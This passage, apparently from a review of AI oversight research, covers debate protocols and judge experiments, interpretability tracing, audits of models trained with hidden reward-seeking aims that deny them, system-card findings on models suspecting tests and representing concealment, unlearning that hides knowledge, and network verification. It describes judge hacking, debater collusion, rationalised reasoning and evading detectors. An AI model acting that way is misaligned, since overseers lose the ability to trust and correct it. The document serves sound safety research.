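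The other case needs only one query, but the source of answers must be a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put in that form, but there is no reason to think human judgement can. The one-query protocol and the fastest protocol for robust computations are secure only against provers with limited computing power.

Other researchers have used single-prover proofs in training. Noga Amit and colleagues introduced self-proving models, which learn to prove to a fixed checking procedure that each answer is correct. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues described prover-verifier games, in which a prover learns to give answers that a verifier can check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues used such games to make language models' solutions easier to follow.

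### When the judge is wrong about the last step

The deterministic theorems assume that the judge is right about the last step. An average error rate understates how much this matters. Suppose a judge would be wrong about 1 per cent of the steps in a 1,000-step argument. If mistakes occurred at random, the judge would decide 99 per cent of debates correctly. But a dishonest Alice can choose where to put the false step, and the judge will accept it in about ten places. If Alice has learned where they are, she can win every time, even when Bob points to the false step. In the invoice example, the judge could make such a mistake if the "2" in £21 looked like a "3".

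Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could work with a judge who is consistently wrong about some questions. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues have since shown that such errors could let a dishonest debater win, and they suggest using a diverse jury. Irving and colleagues had worried about this in 2018, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

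### Experiments with human and model judges

In the earliest experiment, now mostly of historical interest, Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. They then had two programs take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest program won for 88.9 per cent of images. But neither program could lie about a pixel, so they could mislead the classifier only by choosing which pixels to reveal.

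Later tests with language gave mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer questions about a long text. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without this extra access, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Also in 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first significant improvement in judge accuracy from training models to debate.

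Carro and colleagues' own study, published in October 2026, involved 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a mistaken view of the general topic. The baseline was consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it.

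| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly helped the human judges, but they were still right only 57.6 per cent of the time, which is not much better than chance. Voting did better, although those figures come from regrouping answers already collected. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Judgements made with at least 85 per cent confidence after the debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but only about a quarter of judgements were that confident. I would not rely on a single such judge for the last step of an important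 debate.

The results for model judges were mixed. The gains for GPT-5.2 and the losses for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant, but the changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were not. The results only partly supported the jury proposal. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 25.8 per cent of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, those rates were 18.7 and 25.8 per cent.

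Part of the explanation may be that some judges are too weak. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above a certain level of ability. Debate succeeded, for example, with Claude Opus 4.6 debating and Opus 4.5 judging. Too wide a gap in ability between the debaters and the judge is also a problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a fixed gap in ability, but the success rate of all four fell as the overseen system became stronger.

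### Training against a judge

Developers would mainly use debate to produce training rewards, which would reward the debaters for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate with training a single model on an AI judge's scores. The tasks were mathematical, so the researchers could measure true accuracy. In the single-model runs, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy peaked early and then fell. With debate, accuracy took longer to peak but then held steady. The absolute difference was small, but a method that doesn't get worse with more training is valuable.

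Debate can make answers more accurate, but it doesn't stop debaters from exploiting the judge. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) reports both effects. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* used no training, and instead generated several arguments and kept the one the judge liked best. This made answers more accurate on coding, puzzle and formal-proof tasks, with gains of 20 to 40 per cent when choosing from ten. Where debaters had learned to exploit the judge, adding more rounds reduced the problem. Improving the critic along with the proposer made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from having a critic at all.

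The theorems give little assurance that training will find the strategies they describe. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on long texts with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Honest answers and motives

Debate guarantees that the judge accepts the right answer if the protocol's assumptions hold. The guarantee applies either to each question with high probability or to most questions on average. Every protocol assumes that the judge can be trusted at the last step and that the opponent tries to win.

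The theorems don't cover why the debaters play as they do. If telling the truth is the best way to win, a model will tell it whether its goal is honesty, only a high score, or keeping its developers' trust until it can do something they would forbid. Models with these different goals could produce identical debates, and the judge would be right to accept the same answers from all of them. But the models might act very differently as agents, when nobody is scoring them against an opponent. Irving and colleagues suggest holding a separate debate about each action, which would extend the guarantee to those actions but still wouldn't reveal the motive.

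The guarantee can also fail if the debaters have goals other than winning. Alice and Bob are often copies of one model, and if both want a flaw to go unnoticed more than they want to win, Bob may not mention it. The theorems rule this out by assuming that an opponent tries to win. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 design, people judge debates only during training. After that, users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects, so they can't tell whether Bob found no flaw or kept quiet about one.

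## What does mechanistic interpretability show about why a model acts?

Two models with different goals can write the same proof, win the same debate and produce the same log. Any lasting difference between them is inside the network, so mechanistic interpretability researchers look for it there.

### How to trace a circuit

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but many respond to things that seem unrelated. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to convert the neurons' activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time.

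Ameisen and colleagues train this second network to minimise the sum

error + λ × activity

where the error is the gap between its output and the original's, and the activity term is a penalty for active features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes them easier to read, but gives a less accurate copy. The copy for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token, and a normalised error of about 22 per cent.

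The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes include the active features, the prompt's tokens and the likely outputs. Each arrow shows how much one node contributes to another, calculated by multiplying the first node's activation by the weight of the connection. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for answering "Austin" might get 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "name a capital" feature. If its total input is 4, the features leave 0.8 unexplained. The researchers assign that remainder to an error node, which has no arrows leading into it and can't be interpreted.

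Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the nodes that matter least. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87 per cent of the important inputs, one with 55 nodes for 70 per cent, and one with 27 for 58 per cent. People then group similar features by hand and name the groups. The diagrams in published papers are simplified versions of these graphs.

The contributions add up exactly only because the researchers hold the model's attention fixed. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information from one token to another, and the graph shows what information moved but not why. When Claude continues a text about visiting Aunt Sally that breaks off after a second "Aunt", the graph attributes its next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally". The graph leaves out the interesting part, which is that attention picked out the earlier "Sally"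 because it followed the first "Aunt".

### Patching, ablation and steering

An attribution graph describes the copy, which may work differently from the original. To find out, researchers intervene on the original model.

Patching means replacing activations from one prompt with activations from another. Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt and a similar one about Oakland, which is in California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is what should happen if the model first works out the state and then looks up its capital.

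Ablation means switching off part of a model. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger version, pushing the activations of features below zero. Doing this to the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and doing it to the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

Researchers can steer a model by turning one of its parts up or down to control the output. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel and colleagues describe 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku always answered correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. Suppressing a single feature associated with refusal raised it to 93 per cent. The model therefore still had the information it needed to answer. The researchers found that the refusal feature worked by drawing attention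 away from the right option.

These tests are less strict than they look. In Lindsey and colleagues' method, some of the agreement with the graph is automatic, because the procedure fixes activity in the earlier layers at values that match it. Only the later layers and the output can differ from the graph's predictions, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the output. They also chose their feature labels before running the interventions, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But they typically tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

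An ablation that doesn't change the model's answer is hard to interpret. Claude, for example, connects Dallas to Austin both through Texas and directly, so blocking one route might leave the answer the same even if the model normally uses both.

### Calculating or working backwards from a hint

The best-known use of these methods compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning on three questions, each of which requires multiplying a number by five and rounding down the result.

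| Question | What Claude wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × √0.64 | The square root is 0.8, so the answer is 4 | Features for the square root of 64 lead to 0.8 |
| 5 × cos(23423) | It used a calculator | A guess, with no sign of a calculation |
| 5 × cos(23423), where the user says they got 4 | The cosine is about 0.8, so the answer is 4 | The user's 4 and the 5 in the question lead to 0.8 |

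In the first case, the reasoning matches the graph. In the third, Claude needed a number that would give 4 when multiplied by 5, and wrote that number down as the cosine. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, and the right answer is 3. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* calls the result a rationalisation of an incorrect solution.

Someone checking the written steps would find that 5 × 0.8 is 4, but would need a calculator to see that the cosine is wrong. Even then, the mistake would look like poor estimation. The graph shows that the model derived its intermediate step from the answer it was supposed to be checking. A model that reasons this way will tend to approve whatever work people ask it to check.

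The evidence that no calculation took place in the second case is weaker, because it relies on not having found one, and error nodes and attention hide part of the computation. An arrow from the user's 4 to the 0.8, by contrast, is a positive finding that an intervention can test. The claim that there was no calculation is still very plausible here, since the model had no calculator.

We could also detect the backward reasoning without looking inside the model. If the model works backward from the user's suggested answer, suggesting 3 instead of 4 should make it give a cosine near 0.6, and a few reruns would test that. But someone would first have to suspect that the hint affects the reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues argue that forming the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it, and that tracing is most useful for forming hypotheses.

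### How complete are the explanations?

Tracing works on only about a quarter of prompts, and it relies on an imperfect copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues' best copy of a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time, on a test that excluded tokens the original predicts easily.

Error nodes fill the gaps for a particular prompt, and two scores measure how much those nodes matter. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without meeting an error node. A representative graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because gaps accumulate. If a fifth of the input is unexplained at each of two stages, only 0.8 ×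 0.8, or 64 per cent, is traceable through both.

Predictions about interventions get worse in the same way. The graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another correlated fairly well (0.72) with the effect of removing the first feature. The copy also predicted the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later, but its errors grew quickly over further layers.

Attribution graphs are least complete in the cases where an auditor might need them most. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled letters and capitals, Claude refused, but the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, which represent computation the method can't explain. The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be essential to an explanation. For example, Claude's features for being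 unable to answer are on by default, and familiar names switch them off. To explain why Claude invents a fact about someone, a researcher has to notice that those features are inactive and therefore missing from the graph.

Labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they first labelled addition features from examples of text. For instance, they mistook the "6 plus 9" feature in the 36 + 59 circuit for one that represents any sum ending in 5. For addition, they could check every pair of numbers up to 99, but nobody can list every case for a feature that seems to represent deception.

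### Are neurons readable after all?

Much of this difficulty comes from using a copy. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that we mostly don't need one. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover some of the original examples of superposition but now thinks researchers misread them. In the new account, neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected unrelated things.

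Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job and whether weak activations count.

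Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic using a different method. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on two seemingly unrelated kinds of question, about a password-cracking tool and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Facts are still spread over many neurons, and researchers usually have to change a lot of them to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

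*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's follow-up, tests whether descriptions of neurons are useful for prediction. It studies a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Using only a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from its description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

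*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure can be reconciled with Cammarata's 90 per cent, because knowing a neuron's main job is much less than knowing what the network does with it. Suppose we understand 97 per cent of neurons, and a behaviour depends on 50 of them. If the gaps fall at random, the chance that we understand all 50 is about 22 per cent. We would still have to work out how they interact.

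Explaining why a model acts may be harder in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons a model must keep on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Across the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token, because it has so many more in total.

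It is also unclear how far neurons can replace learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits traced through neurons were as small as those traced through the features of sparse autoencoders, a common kind of second network. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had found that features clearly outperformed neurons, but they used a different kind of second network and different measures.

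testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, questions the results from another direction. Researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen, including on inputs unlike the training data. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text might fail on exactly those inputs.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

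Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't prove that an explanation is the right one. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively and found many explanations that passed standard tests. Different circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal states. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning the evidence doesn't single out one answer.

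Here is a made-up network that shows the problem. It takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and has to report whether they differ. It has four units:

- A is 1 if at least one input is 1.
- B is 1 if both inputs are 1.
- C is 1 if only x is 1.
- D is 1 if only y is 1.

The network computes ½(A − B) + ½(C + D) and answers "different" if the total is above ¼. If we delete C and D, the total is ½ when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so every answer is still correct. The same happens if we delete A and B instead. One researcher could therefore report that the network subtracts "both" (B) from "at least one" (A), and another that it adds up the two ways of being different (C and D). Each circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own, but neither is a full account of what the network computes.

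The meaning of a single unit can be ambiguous too. B could be multiplying its inputs or picking the smaller one, because the two operations give the same results for zeros and ones. If it later received 2 and 3, it would output 6 if it multiplies and 2 if it picks the smaller. Either account works for predicting the network's behavior on inputs already tested, but people mostly want mechanistic explanations to predict what a model will do in new situations, where the choice between accounts matters.

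More varied interventions can rule out some alternative explanations. For example, copying activations from questions about months into plain addition problems showed that Llama wasn't counting round a circle of twelve. But researchers have to think of an alternative before they can test it. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recommend testing every explanation against explicit rivals and reporting the uncertainty. They point out that several interpretability methods, including some that use interventions, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a similar false result, in which a dead salmon's brain seemed to respond to photographs of people because the analysis of the scan hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons.

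### Searching for a hidden aim

Researchers can measure how well audits find hidden aims by training a model to have one and asking people to look for it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this by first training a model on documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, the automated judges that score answers during training. According to one document, these judges give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the judges. It also learned not to reveal this aim when asked.

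Four teams who knew nothing about the training had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using a mixture of learned features, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. It had neither the model's weights nor the training data, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of interpretability from the effect of access to the data.

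Lindsey and colleagues later traced circuits in a model with the same kind of aim. They found features representing reward-model flaws that were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the flaws were irrelevant. This could help auditors, who might look for features tied to the assistant's role in general.

But the aim was harder to see in individual answers. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the reward-model features changed this to "vegetables", so those features did affect the answer. In the attribution graph, however, they contributed only weakly to "Chocolate", and ordinary cooking features, such as ones for herbs, contributed more. Training seems to have given the model a direct habit of recommending chocolate as well as the general aim. An auditor who saw only this graph might have concluded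 that the model was just mistaken about soup, and missed the aim.

In later experiments, researchers gave the job to AI agents. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an agent with interpretability tools found the planted aim in 13 per cent of its attempts. Combining the findings of many attempts raised the success rate to 42 per cent. *AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models deny the behaviour when asked directly.

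An auditing agent did best on *AuditBench* with tools that only prompt the model, especially ones that use another model to generate varied prompts. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped. Several tools that produced good evidence on their own didn't make the agent more successful, apparently because it failed to use that evidence well. The training method also made a large difference, and models that learned the target behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples.

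Internal access may help more when the auditor also has a copy of the model from before the suspicious training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and found that most appeared to hide it instead. If a model fails every question about hacking, its answers don't show whether the knowledge is gone or only blocked. If it is blocked, someone could remove the block.

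### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic has used evidence of this kind in its system cards since 2025. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, describes the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card as an influential case. During safety tests, the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour might have depended on that suspicion. Anthropic suppressed activation patterns associated with the suspicion, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. The transcripts could not have shown this, because they recorded only the model's behaviour while the suspicion was present.

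The 2026 system cards use internal evidence to investigate particular incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reported a different answer from the one a tool had returned, and attribution graphs suggested that it was reporting an answer it had already worked out itself. In early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during some forbidden actions, even when the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had represented its actions as deceptive. This evidence is useful but depends heavily on how the features are labelled. A feature that responds to the topic of concealment would also be active if the model were considering whether an action might look like concealment.

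Anthropic expects to need these methods more. Its interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and now concentrates on monitoring for misbehaviour that models don't write about and on finding the causes of incidents (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

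### Could interpretability show that no harmful mechanism exists?

The most ambitious hope for interpretability is that researchers could examine a whole model and certify that nothing in it would cause serious harm. Behavioural tests can't do this, because a model might behave well until it meets a condition the testers never tried, whereas a complete account of the mechanism would include that condition.

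Nanda argued in May 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Current methods make errors, and those errors accumulate. Networks also contain many small, messy mechanisms, and researchers would have to check all of them to show that something is absent. They can't easily measure how often they would miss deception, because they have few real examples to test their methods on. A very capable system might also learn to evade the tools.

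The results on completeness support Nanda's view. A graph that leaves a fifth of the important inputs unexplained could easily miss a mechanism, and it covers only one prompt. If Cammarata is right, researchers could study the network's own neurons instead of an imperfect copy, which would remove one obstacle. They would still have to understand how the neurons combine on inputs nobody has tried.

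A model needs to represent what people believe in order to teach them, and it could use the same features to deceive them. Even a full list of the model's parts wouldn't show which uses are harmful, so a certificate would still need a specification of harm.

Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own method, estimating that finding nothing would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. As a made-up example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that an audit never raises a false alarm but finds a real aim only 30 per cent of the time. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden aim is still about 7 per cent. If the audit found 95 per cent of such aims, the chance would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Real detection rates may be lower than those in experiments like Marks and colleagues', because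 an aim that researchers planted could be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

The evidence still has some value, and Nanda doesn't claim otherwise. Behavioural tests and written reasoning are unreliable too, so the best defence is to combine methods that fail in different ways. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of hidden aims and internal audits miss 70 per cent. Together they will miss only 14 per cent if their failures are independent, but they will still miss 20 per cent if the audits find only aims that the behavioural tests have already caught.

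Interpretability therefore adds to other methods only to the extent that it catches what they miss. The unlearning results suggest that it sometimes does, while *AuditBench* suggests that it can add little. Developers could also lose this benefit by training a model until a particular detector stops flagging it, because the model might learn to avoid the detector while keeping the behaviour it was meant to catch.

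### Predicting mistakes from the circuit

Faulty reasoning is easier to study than hidden aims because researchers can often find out which steps are wrong. In 2025, Zheng Zhao and colleagues at Meta introduced Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which tries to predict whether a step is wrong from the computation that produced it. The method works in four stages:

1. Replace parts of Llama-3.1-8B with a more readable copy made of features.
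2. Draw an attribution graph for each step of the model's written reasoning.
3. Summarise each graph in numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they connect.
4. Train a simple classifier on steps already marked right or wrong.

The classifier's score is how often it rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. CRV scored about 92 per cent on artificial arithmetic problems, 76 per cent on artificial logic problems and 70 per cent on school maths word problems. The best alternative, which used the model's output scores or activations without a graph, scored about 76 per cent on the arithmetic.

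The classifier could have picked up on something that accompanies mistakes without causing them, such as long or unusual expressions. To test for causation, Zhao and colleagues examined a step where the model had multiplied before finishing an addition inside brackets. They suppressed one feature associated with multiplication, and the model did the addition first and got the right answer. This is good evidence that the feature helped cause that mistake, but it doesn't show that the classifier's other predictions have causes as easy to find.

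The signs of a mistake also differed between types of problem, so a classifier trained on one type did worse on the others. This limits CRV's usefulness. A calculator would catch every wrong step in arithmetic without any graph. CRV would be more valuable for steps that nobody can check directly, but somebody would first have to mark which of those steps are wrong to train the classifier on them.

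## Can a network's behaviour be proved without understanding the network?

Once training ends, a network is a fixed formula, so people can try to prove things about its output as they do for a sorting program. Such a proof covers every input in a stated range, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt. Existing tools can prove narrow properties of some networks without any account of what the neurons do. The proofs get much harder as networks grow, and some researchers hope that an explanation of how the network works can shorten them.

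### Proving that no input is unsafe

In the problem that *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes, a verifier receives a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, and must determine whether any input that meets the condition leads to an unsafe output. If none does, the network is safe in this sense on all inputs that meet the condition, even if there are infinitely many.

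Here is a tiny example. The inputs x₁ and x₂ can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and there are two neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. We want to prove that the output, y = h₁ + h₂, never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method is to pass ranges through the network. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. That puts y between 0 and 2, which is true but doesn't rule out 1.6. The ranges don't reflect that h₁ and h₂ can't both be 1. When h₁ is 1, x₁ must be 1 and x₂ must be 0, which makes h₂ 0.

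A better method keeps formulas instead of ranges. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Therefore:

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, which proves the property. In a bigger network, the straight lines usually leave some slack at each neuron, and the slack can build up over the layers until the bound is useless. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases, one where a neuron's sum is positive and one where it isn't, and the neuron follows a linear formula in each. In the small network, y is x₁ − x₂ in one case and x₂ − x₁ in the other, and neither can exceed 1.

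A person who noticed that the network calculates the distance between its two inputs could have skipped all of this, because two numbers from 0 to 1 can't be more than 1 apart.

### Why is an exact answer so hard to get?

Splitting on every neuron always settles the question eventually, but each split can double the number of cases. *Reluplex* (2017) describes an exact verifier and its tests on ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property tested was that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations of positive and non-positive sums.

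Reluplex extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input and corrects this later, splitting into cases only when necessary. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the method to image networks, notes that many problems need no splits on most neurons. Avoiding these splits made it possible to analyse networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle.

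But no such trick is likely to work on every network, because deciding whether an unsafe input exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, once we know which neurons are positive, checking for an unsafe input only requires solving a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can do quickly.

To see why the problem is as hard as any in NP, we can turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks for yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of rules, such as "a or b or not c". We make each variable an input between 0 and 1 and add a neuron for each rule. The neuron for this rule is ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the values break the rule and 0 if they satisfy it. To exclude values such as ½, we also add, for each variable a, the output ReLU(2a − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2a), which is 1 only when a is 0 or 1.

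We call an output unsafe if every rule neuron gives 0 and all of these extra outputs give 1. Some input then produces an unsafe output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

Verifiers still do well on many practical cases. Researchers compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. One network from past editions is an image classifier with 138 million weights, and the questions about it cover changes ranging from a single pixel to a slight change in every pixel.

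The property researchers study most is robustness to small changes. A proof might show that a classifier gives one photograph of a stop sign the same label after any change of up to 1 per cent to each pixel. This covers far more images than anyone could test, but it doesn't cover a photograph of another stop sign. Proving that a language model never produces unsafe text would also require a formula for unsafe text, which brings back the difficulty of specifying harm.

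### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs, and to find out whether knowing its mechanism would shorten the proof. They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model started from different random weights. On average, the models got 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs right.

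Each model has a single layer, which uses attention to combine information from the four numbers. The researchers found that a model attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its weight in the attention calculation by about 3.4. If the input is 3, 9, 10, 5, about 77 per cent of the attention goes to the 10 and 22 per cent to the 9, so 10 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and the direct path from the last number to the output has little effect.

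A proof here consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program uses a model's weights to calculate a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and the argument shows that the bound holds whatever the weights are. The researchers measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

Checking the model by brute force doesn't require understanding how it works. The program runs the model on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) inputs and counts the right answers, which takes about 140 trillion operations.

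The "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would if it filled all the spare places. If the model is right about simpler inputs that use the same numbers, such as 3, 3, 10, 5 and 9, 9, 10, 5, it must also be right about 3, 9, 10, 5. The program then has to consider only combinations of three numbers, and it can look up most of the arithmetic in tables it has already calculated.

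The "sub-cubic" proofs consider only pairs, so they depend more heavily on the explanation. Since attention depends on a number's size, the program can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the most harmful one is present. Researchers usually test an explanation by setting the unexplained parts of a network to zero or to an average, but these proofs set them to the worst possible values.

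| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, cruder bound on sums | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

All five rows are averages over the same 151 models. The 70.2 per cent is the lower bound on accuracy that this proof guarantees, so the models' actual accuracy may be higher.

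The last column measures how much of the model's behaviour the explanation leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers someone would still need to look up to describe the behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right. Without an explanation, that means 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs three 64-by-64 tables, one each for attention, copying and the direct path, plus two small tables for position, or roughly 2¹⁴ numbers in total. Across the 102 kinds of proof the researchers tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained.

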